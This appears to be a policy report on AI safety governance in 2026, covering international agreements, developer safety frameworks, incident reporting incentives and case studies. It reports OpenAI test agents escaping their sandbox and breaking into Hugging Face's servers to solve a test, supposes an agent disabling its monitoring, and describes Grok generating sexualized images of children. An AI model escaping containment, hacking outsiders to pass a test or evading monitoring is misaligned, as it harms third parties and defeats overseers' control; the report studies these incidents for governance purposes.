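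Someone would still have to set the thresholds, as governments had hoped to do after Seoul, and the developer's home state would have to let others see the test results. The United States rejects such oversight, so the institution might verify only the models of countries already willing to accept it. The commitment is also weak, because the signers asked states to "explore" the idea and set no date. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders, but when reporters asked whether Canada was leading these efforts, its AI minister pointed to domestic legislation and Canada's investment in safety research.

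### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened a meeting of about fifty participants, some by video, that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Reports differ on who signed it. The Canadian prime minister's office lists the leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil-society groups. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces the full list.

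Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* lists Japan among the countries that endorsed the Call, but Japan is not on the list of signatories. The error probably comes from confusing attendance with signing. Leaders from Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, as did the US Treasury Secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Her British counterpart, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and wanted AI to feature prominently in Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports. The Call remains open to new signatories.

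This agreement covers more than the American-Chinese channel. The signers will develop a common framework for testing advanced models, especially for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. They also promised to strengthen early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents". If they use "control incident" as the American agencies did three weeks earlier, a warning could be required even when an agent exceeds its limits without doing harm.

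Two of the governments' promises are unusual. The first is to create confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These could help when a company has a motive to stay silent, such as after a theft of its model weights. The second is to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. None of the other agreements deals with compensation, although a country would want to know who must pay it if a foreign AI agent caused deaths in its hospitals.

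The weak point of the warnings is that the Call does not yet give companies an international office to notify. Its signers agreed only to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. The promise to warn changes little in EU members such as Finland, France and the Netherlands, where developers must already report to the AI Office. It could add more in Canada and Bahrain, which are outside the EU's reporting system.

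The Call also aims to help signers "formulate collective responses to emerging threats", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Read generously, this could include joint warnings or restrictions. Developers also promised to set up ways of shutting down their own systems, which goes beyond notifying others and sharing information. But the published accounts mention no agreement by governments to order a shutdown together, and the text is not binding. The French communiqué gives no timetable for the commitments and no penalties for failing to meet them. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up.

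American companies signed, but neither the American nor the Chinese government did. Of the ten companies, only Mistral AI and Cohere clearly have their headquarters in a country that signed. Some of the six signatory states host large data centres, which gives them authority over the machines there. But if OpenAI or Anthropic failed to send a promised warning, the American government would not have broken any promise of its own, and the signatory states could do little beyond complaining or using their markets as leverage.

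The Call does only moderately well on Floridi's four signs of a pledge that leads to binding rules. It gives tasks to identifiable parties, and the public repository would allow some monitoring. But the French communiqué mentions neither a review date nor a schedule for negotiating a treaty.

### Guterres's deadline

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Independent oversight would go beyond the Paris Call, under which governments and companies largely supervise themselves.

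As Secretary-General, Guterres can propose such a framework but cannot adopt one, and his proposal does not bind any state. In 2023 he urged governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and they have not done so. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework. But the UN does include the hundred or so states that Chesterman found outside every leading AI initiative. A framework negotiated there would need the support of many of them, and would still need US cooperation to cover most of the AI systems it concerned.

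| Agreement or proposal | Harms named | Response step | Who accepted it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm, especially through cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation | None | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | None; thresholds planned | 27 countries, including the US but not China, and the EU | No |
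| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | AI risks in general | None | 58 states, including China but not the US, the EU and the African Union Commission | No |
| Twenty-country statement, 22 September 2026 | Agents that evade test safeguards or enter real systems without permission | None yet; states would meet at capability thresholds | 20 countries, not including the US | No |
| American-Chinese channel, 25–26 September 2026 | "Incidents", undefined | Step 1, planned | The US and China | No |
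| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Serious cyber incidents and loss of control; weapons risks in testing | Steps 1 and 2, promised | 6 states, 10 companies, 4 civil-society groups | No |
| Guterres's call, 23 November 2026 | AI risks in general | None specified | No state so far | No |

### Whether stronger agreement has to wait for a crisis

Chatham House argued in March 2026 that strong coordination on AI may come only after a crisis. This supports its advice to draft agreements in advance, because a government that changes its mind in an emergency will want a text it can sign that week.

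Nuclear history gives the argument some support. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments agreed on a hotline the following June. States adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. In both cases governments quickly accepted something they could have arranged years before. But they accepted only a way to communicate and a duty to notify, which are mild responses on the scale used here, so the speed of these agreements doesn't show that a disaster would make states accept restrictions on their own companies.

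Other crises produced less agreement. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 appeared, and they postponed the most disputed part, on sharing virus samples and the vaccines made from them. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China suspended military contacts with the United States. A crisis between rivals can cut off the communication they need to manage it, especially when one believes the other caused it on purpose.

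The agreements of 2026 followed incidents much smaller than Chernobyl. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Within four months of the break-in, twenty countries had cited such incidents in a joint statement, the United States and China had announced their channel, and the signers of the Paris Call had promised to report serious incidents. The incidents probably hastened these steps but cannot fully explain them, because Trump and Xi had already discussed an AI dialogue in May, and the Bletchley Declaration came nearly three years earlier.

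Since the incidents, agreement has become stronger in some respects and weaker in others. The Paris Call is more concrete than the Seoul statement about warnings and liability, but only six states support it, down from 27, and the United States is no longer among them. The institution proposed by the twenty countries would go further than either, but it is only an idea to explore. The record so far fits Chatham House's argument, since moderate shocks brought modest commitments and no government accepted a joint restriction. This is weak confirmation, because whenever strong coordination fails to appear, a defender of the argument can say the crisis was not bad enough. It would count against the argument if governments made a binding agreement on restrictions in a year without serious incidents, or if a deadly AI disaster led them to do no more than they had already promised.

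The response to such a disaster may depend on where it starts. If a model harmed people in both the United States and China and clearly acted on nobody's orders, the two governments would have a common problem, as the Soviet Union and its neighbours did after Chernobyl. If an American AI agent shut down hospitals in Shanghai during a dispute over chips, Chinese leaders might assume an attack and refuse to take the call. The channel exists for the second case. The two governments could easily write its contacts, definitions and rules now, but would find them very hard to negotiate while officials in Beijing were still trying to find out who had attacked them.

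## What AI developers have agreed

If Chinese officials contacted the US government about an incident involving an American AI agent in a Shanghai hospital, American officials would have to ask the developer what had happened. Developers are often the first to notice an incident. They also hold the logs and can switch off a model that runs on servers they control.

AI developers widely agree on which harms are gravest. They have promised much less about reporting incidents, and almost nothing about stopping when outsiders order them to.

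### The Seoul commitments and what became of them

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate document from the ministers' statement. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

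The companies chose their own thresholds and did not promise to report incidents. The leading American developers published frameworks, but at least one has since weakened its promise to stop. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did, but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

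Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that has doubled the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic must match their precautions. The promise does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. If Anthropic went ahead in that case because its rivals were no safer, it would have to publish its reasoning and get approval from its board and from the trust that oversees the company.

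Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* records a criticism by Nathan Calvin, a policy campaigner, that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. GovAI, a research institute, is more sympathetic to Anthropic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

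Anthropic has since done more than its policy requires. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It wants the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, which means making a model behave as its developer intends. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions are costly, but Anthropic can reverse them at any time, so governments cannot count on a similar delay next time.

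### Shared harms, different thresholds

The table compares Anthropic's policy with four other American frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. It also covers a scheme that Z.ai is preparing with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, describe it in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Developers revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so each row gives the date of the edition it describes.

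| Developer | Harms named | Casualty or dollar threshold | Promised action | Duty to tell governments or rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | No figure; compares novel weapons with COVID-19 | Keep up safeguards and publish risk reports; delay in the two situations above | None for incidents; will share findings on weapons threats with policymakers |
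| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards before release at "high" capability, and during development at "critical" | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI | None | Release only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable | Aims to tell governments if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety; may tell others |
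| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | None | No release at "high" risk; stop development at "critical" risk | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberterrorism; loss of control | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | Block dangerous requests; may shut a system down temporarily | May notify police of an imminent threat |
| Z.ai, draft, 2026 | Not specified in the commentary | None given | Full release, staged release or no release until a review is complete | None given |

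All five American companies name chemical and biological weapons, the harm for which states also have the strongest rules. Four also name cyberattacks, while Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for them, though the company addresses other risks in its usage policy. The companies agree less on loss of control. Meta's 2025 framework does not cover it, and OpenAI's covers it mainly through self-improvement.

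The companies also define catastrophe differently. If a terrorist used a chatbot's advice in an attack that killed 500 people, the death toll would be well above xAI's figure but below OpenAI's. These figures describe the risks each company plans for, and no company has promised to act once a death toll reaches them. If governments wanted one threshold for all developers, they would have to negotiate it.

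Most of the promised actions depend on what a model can do in tests, so a developer can follow its framework without ever telling anyone about an incident. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which might eventually reveal an incident but is much too slow to serve as a warning. GovAI says these reports still rely largely on the company's own account.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed commitments on testing, security and transparency through an industry association. Like the Seoul text, these commitments set no common threshold for harm.

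### The White House accord

American developers went a little further together on 29 September 2026. Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its main clauses. Each company that trains or deploys the most advanced models commits to four layers of control:

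1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
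4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The clause on hacking comes close to a shared judgement that control incidents are unacceptable, since it makes no exception for an agent that breaks in without doing damage. However, the reports go no further than the company's board. Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord doesn't require companies to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadline.

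The outside audit is also weaker than it sounds. The auditor assesses whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. A developer with modest controls that work could therefore pass an audit that a developer with ambitious controls that sometimes fail might not. Lee and Hedlin recommend that an industry association or a government agency choose and pay the auditors, so that they don't depend on the company they assess.

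Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that turning the measures into law might make sense. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start. The accord assigns definite tasks to identifiable people, which Floridi considers one sign of a pledge that leads to binding rules, but it sets no timetable for such rules.

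### Who hears about an incident

The Paris Call is the broadest promise by developers to warn outsiders, but Google and Meta did not sign it, BetaKit reports. The EU's Code of Practice has firmer deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI accepted only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta still has to obey the AI Act itself, which allows large fines for failing to report incidents. For a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, equal to about ten minutes of that developer's revenue.

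Lee and Hedlin write that no American federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills to require this have stalled in Congress. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways to report hacks and other incidents, but it is not a regulator. The main federal agency for testing AI has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

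The Chinese government has more power over its companies but does not always know what to ask them for. Besides the rule on reporting cybersecurity incidents, China's internet regulator has recently called on developers to monitor their models' behaviour, test their safety and guard against loss of control. Responsibility is divided among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's logs. If an American warning arrived through the new incident channel, the official who received it might have to find an agency with authority over the developer and someone who could understand the developer's answer.

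Rival developers also need to know about incidents, because a flaw in common testing software that lets agents reach the internet at one company may also exist at another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. To do so, the others would need technical details from OpenAI.

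The main arrangement for sharing information about AI risks between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement has no public deadline for sharing and no public list of incidents that members must disclose. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members when the others signed it, so a warning might not have reached the company most likely to repeat the mistake.

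### Reasons to disclose and to stay silent

A company that admits an incident gives the victims evidence for a lawsuit. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and that the claimants argue the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A detailed disclosure can also help attackers, or show competitors how a developer tests its models.

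A company that hides an incident also takes a risk, because someone else may reveal it. Let *D* be the cost of disclosing the incident, *H* the cost if the company hides it and outsiders find out, and *q* the probability that they do. If hiding the incident costs nothing unless outsiders find out, disclosure has the lower expected cost when *D* is less than *qH*. For example, if disclosure would cost $50 million and exposure $200 million, disclosing saves the company money on average only if the chance of exposure is above one in four.

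These figures are invented, but they help explain which incidents the public is likely to hear about. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, the victim has its own logs and may trace the intrusion, so the chance of exposure might be 80%. If an agent disables its monitoring inside the developer's own network and an engineer stops it in time, only a few employees know. At a 5% chance of exposure, hiding the incident would cost an expected $10 million, a fifth of the cost of disclosing it. Developers therefore have the weakest incentive to disclose near misses.

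California's penalty would add at most $1 million per violation to *H*, which hardly affects this calculation. The EU's maximum fine could change the calculation completely if the law clearly covered the event.

It might be easier to raise the chance that incidents are exposed. Amodei proposes that each leading developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees and let them report incidents. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators would be free to publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Employees can also expose incidents. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

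Liability makes companies more careful before an incident, but it also gives them a reason to say less afterwards. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation. Regulators could protect early warnings while still letting victims sue.

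Amodei also believes that good conduct benefits a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. Amodei is describing the good influence of the company he runs, though the mechanism is believable. There is also evidence of pressure to put speed ahead of safety. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face incident, while executives called for faster testing.

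### Pausing together

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability may want to stop work but fear that its rivals will overtake it. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme to deal with this:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
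4. Researchers study the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only once it has met agreed safety conditions.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run such a scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, or all hire the same auditor, who would tell the rest when one of them failed a test. Alternatively, governments could make pausing a legal requirement.

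In September 2026 a model escaped OpenAI's testing environment and reached the open internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most advanced models, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety requirements. OpenAI had in effect carried out the second step of the scheme, but no contract or law required its rivals to stop, and neither did the White House accord signed days later.

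A contract between developers could violate American competition law, which treats most agreements among rivals to limit output as illegal. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price because cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. An agreement to delay AI models differs in many ways, but a company's lawyers would still worry about it. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is legally difficult and suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

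A shared auditor might be easier to arrange, because each developer could decide for itself how to respond to a warning. The accord already requires every signatory to use an outside auditor or evaluator. If several chose the same one and let it relay warnings, they would have part of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. More seriously, a test failure at one company could halt work at all of them, so developers might test less thoroughly or choose easier tests to avoid an expensive pause.

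On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei published his second essay the same day. The heads of two competing developers now publicly favour common limits, which was not true when Alaga and Schuett wrote, but neither has promised to stop when the other does.

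### Letting outsiders order a halt

Amodei also wants a law that would let the authorities block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if it posed an unacceptable risk to society or lacked the safeguards its capabilities required. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the authorities could extend that period. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving their successors without human involvement. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself.

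Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill to outlaw superintelligence, thinks the proposed slowdown is not enough. Calvin objects that an earlier draft bill by Anthropic, which leaked, seemed to set an extremely high bar before the executive branch could block a model. If so, officials could rarely use that power in time. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

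Under Amodei's plan, the power to halt would belong to the home state, so a harmed country would still have to persuade the United States to use it. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China, but he stresses how hard it would be to verify that each side complies. The Paris Call's promise to shut systems down leaves the decision to the company.

The EU already has a limited power that does not depend on companies' agreement. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market, and can fine a provider that refuses. But an American company could still use its model internally in California, where many of the 2026 incidents could just as easily have happened.

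### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can't fully keep a promise to shut down an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and the developer doesn't control those copies. Suppose a developer publishes a model on Monday and learns on Friday that it gives expert help with nerve gas. By then 10,000 people have copies. The developer can delete the original file and shut down its own servers, but the copies keep working. It can change the licence, but a terrorist would ignore it. Releasing a safer version doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody has to install it, and a user with modest skills can often retrain the old one to ignore its safeguards.

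Lee and Hedlin note that once a model is public, its developer also sees much less of how people use, modify and abuse it. Any relevant logs belong to whoever runs the copy. A developer's promise to report incidents then covers only those it hears about, perhaps from the press.

This affects several companies that have promised to be able to shut down their systems or to withhold dangerous ones. Mistral AI, which signed the Paris Call, has built much of its reputation on open-weight models, and so has Z.ai. The problem also affects developers of closed models. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions applies only if all of them have contained the risk, so a single highly capable open-weight model without reliable safeguards would prevent the promise from applying.

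Open weights have safety benefits. Independent researchers can examine a model without the developer's permission, and a government that suspects a model of causing an incident can test it directly instead of waiting for a foreign company to cooperate. A country without its own leading developer can also keep using an open model if relations with the developer's home country break down. These benefits are greatest for models that can do little serious harm.

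For more dangerous models, the decision has to come before release. Z.ai and Concordia AI propose sorting models into three zones. Developers could fully publish models in the green zone. Yellow-zone models would need a gradual release, with controlled access for vetted researchers, and red-zone models would have to wait for a review. A promise to test a model before release is more realistic than a promise to withdraw it afterwards, but a mistaken release is permanent. The test results would be most useful to other governments before the model is published, while they could still ask the home state to intervene. After publication, they could ask hosting sites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them, but they could not remove copies on private computers.

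## The norms applied to three recent incidents

In all three incidents, the operator controlled the servers and could switch the system off. xAI could disable image editing in its chatbot Grok, OpenAI could stop its test agents, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could end its own experiment. The incidents therefore test the norms under fairly easy conditions. An open-weight model would be a harder case, because nobody can withdraw it once it is published.

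The actions an agreement would have permitted depend on its terms, so suppose that two agreements had been in force and that all the countries involved, including the United States, had joined both. The minimal agreement lists four harms: help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and sexual images of children. Its members must notify one another and share information (steps 1 and 2). The broader agreement adds sexual images of non-consenting adults, break-ins to any outsider's computers, and near misses. It also names a panel that can require members to restrict a system together (step 4).

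### Grok's sexualized images

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress the people in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both businesses, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. By its conservative estimate, 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women.

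The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that Musk had sued in 2023 over earlier research on X, checked a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and found 101 sexualized images of children. Applying that rate to the 4.6 million images reported in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives about 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The Center's estimate of 3 million sexualized images of people of all ages is looser, because its definition of "sexualized" includes people in swimwear.

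The images crossed borders as soon as Grok posted them, and anyone could see them, so governments didn't need a warning. The company had no excuse for missing the problem either. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January Grok's account had announced that "we've identified lapses in safeguards". A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its makers knew, but three days later X's head of product celebrated record engagement on the site. X limited image-making to paying users on 8 January, and about a week later it stopped the account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app and website continued to produce sexual images in private.

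The case meets some existing triggers but not others. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in its automated incident monitor, classes the case as an incident, and it qualifies for escalation under the eight criteria of Gomez and colleagues. California's SB 53 would not require a report without death, bodily injury or a much larger catastrophe. The case also falls outside the American category of control incidents, because users asked for the images. Both imagined agreements would have covered it, but the minimal one only for the images of children.

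### Many separate responses

Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases ask a court to block a site. The law it enforces protects only people in the UK.

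Indonesia acted faster. On 10 January it suspended access to Grok and demanded an explanation from X, calling nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*). Malaysia also moved to block the chatbot. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) describes the two as the first countries to take action against it.

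In the United States, the pressure on xAI came from the states. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) reports that on 16 January Bonta demanded an immediate stop and gave the company five days to confirm what steps it was taking. A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general made a similar demand, according to the Washington State Attorney General. India asked for compliance reports, Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents. French police searched X's Paris offices in February.

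xAI responded by blocking such images where they were illegal, so a woman's protection depended on the law of the country in which somebody typed the request.

Even the quickest governments acted too late to prevent most of the harm. Indonesia's suspension came two days after X's first restriction, by which time Grok had posted millions of images. The early inquiries may well have pushed X to act, but a joint restriction would have had to take effect within about a week to prevent most of the harm, and none of the regulators' formal procedures is that fast. Ofcom's decision on Grok was still pending in mid-October, when it gave the update covered in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The Commission had not decided its case by 3 December.

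In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) doubts that Europe's problem was a lack of rules. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its services. X produced three annual reports without mentioning Grok, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The EU has since banned nudification tools, but Vergnolle asks whether vigorous enforcement of the older law would have been better.

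### Missing channels or missing will

Governments did not respond jointly, even though hardly anyone defends sexual images of children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* calls this "a clear failure of infrastructure rather than political will". It argues that major jurisdictions reacted within days but had no channel for acting together. The article proposes a rapid response network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, that would exchange data within 24 to 48 hours of a cross-border harm. Governments would also sign agreements requiring each to respond using the powers its own law provides.

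Digital Watch's *UK considers regulatory action after Grok’s deepfake images on X* reports that Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had to consult Canada and Australia separately about a coordinated response. Regulators set their own deadlines and asked X overlapping questions.

But regulators did have one channel, the Global Privacy Assembly, their international association. On 23 February, 61 privacy authorities used it to issue a joint warning. In the full text, JOIC's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), they ask companies for robust safeguards, quick removal of harmful images and special protection for children, and say they aim to share information about enforcement. The statement is a joint warning at step 3, issued seven weeks after the surge, and includes part of step 2. It names no company. The signatories are authorities rather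 than countries (five are Canadian), and none is from Indonesia or Malaysia. Jahangir (2026), in *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes*, notes that the statement is not binding and that the United States has no federal privacy regulator that could have joined.

The American government's conduct is harder to reconcile with the argument about infrastructure. When Britain considered banning X, a State Department official said of the US response that "nothing is off the table", according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk’s X*. French prosecutors asked the US Justice Department to help with their investigation. The department refused in April and accused France of using its courts to interfere with an American business, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Petrequin (2026), *French prosecutors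 summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity”*. France already had a channel for its request, and a faster one would only have brought the same refusal sooner.

The United States and France are both parties to the 2000 protocol on child pornography, which obliges them to give each other "the greatest measure of assistance" in investigating it. But the French inquiry also covered Holocaust denial and suspected manipulation of X's algorithms, which made it easier for Washington to call the whole case an attack on a platform for speech. A request confined to the images of children would have been harder to refuse, though it might still have failed.

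The near-universal condemnation also applied only to the images of children, a small part of what Grok produced. The centre estimated that children appeared in 23,000 of 3 million sexualized images, or less than 1%. The rest showed adults, and laws on such images vary widely between countries. A ban on the feature would mostly have affected the images of adults. Canada, one of the two countries that Starmer consulted, distanced itself from a ban.

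The claim about missing channels therefore holds for the countries that wanted to act, but not for the United States, whose help mattered most. American officials were divided. Dozens of state attorneys general wanted xAI to do more, but the federal government handles requests from abroad. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, a privacy lawyer quoted by Jahangir, sees a similar problem in the case of Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that regulators in several countries pursued in parallel. She says enforcement is "virtually impossible" without support from a company's local authorities.

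The minimal agreement would have added little to what governments could already see. It would mainly have supported a narrow French request for evidence about the images of children. The thicker agreement could have shut down Grok's image editing in every member country if the panel had decided within days and the United States had complied. Given the events of January and April, it seems unlikely that the United States would have complied.

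### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intrusion into Hugging Face was almost the reverse of the Grok case, because for several days the victim did not know who was responsible. OpenAI's technical report gives this timeline:

- 8 July 2026: agents in a cybersecurity test get round OpenAI's controls and reach the internet.
- 11–13 July: they break into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for material that would help them solve the test.
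- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the break-in.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe.
- 19 July: an alert draws attention to suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds the connection, tells Hugging Face and starts containment.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.
- 25 July: it stops all training and use of the main model involved, an internal research prototype.
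- 29 July: it finds and shuts down one more version from the same family.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Nobody was hurt, but the exposed secrets, large repair job and lost trust are enough to count as an incident under the OECD's definition.

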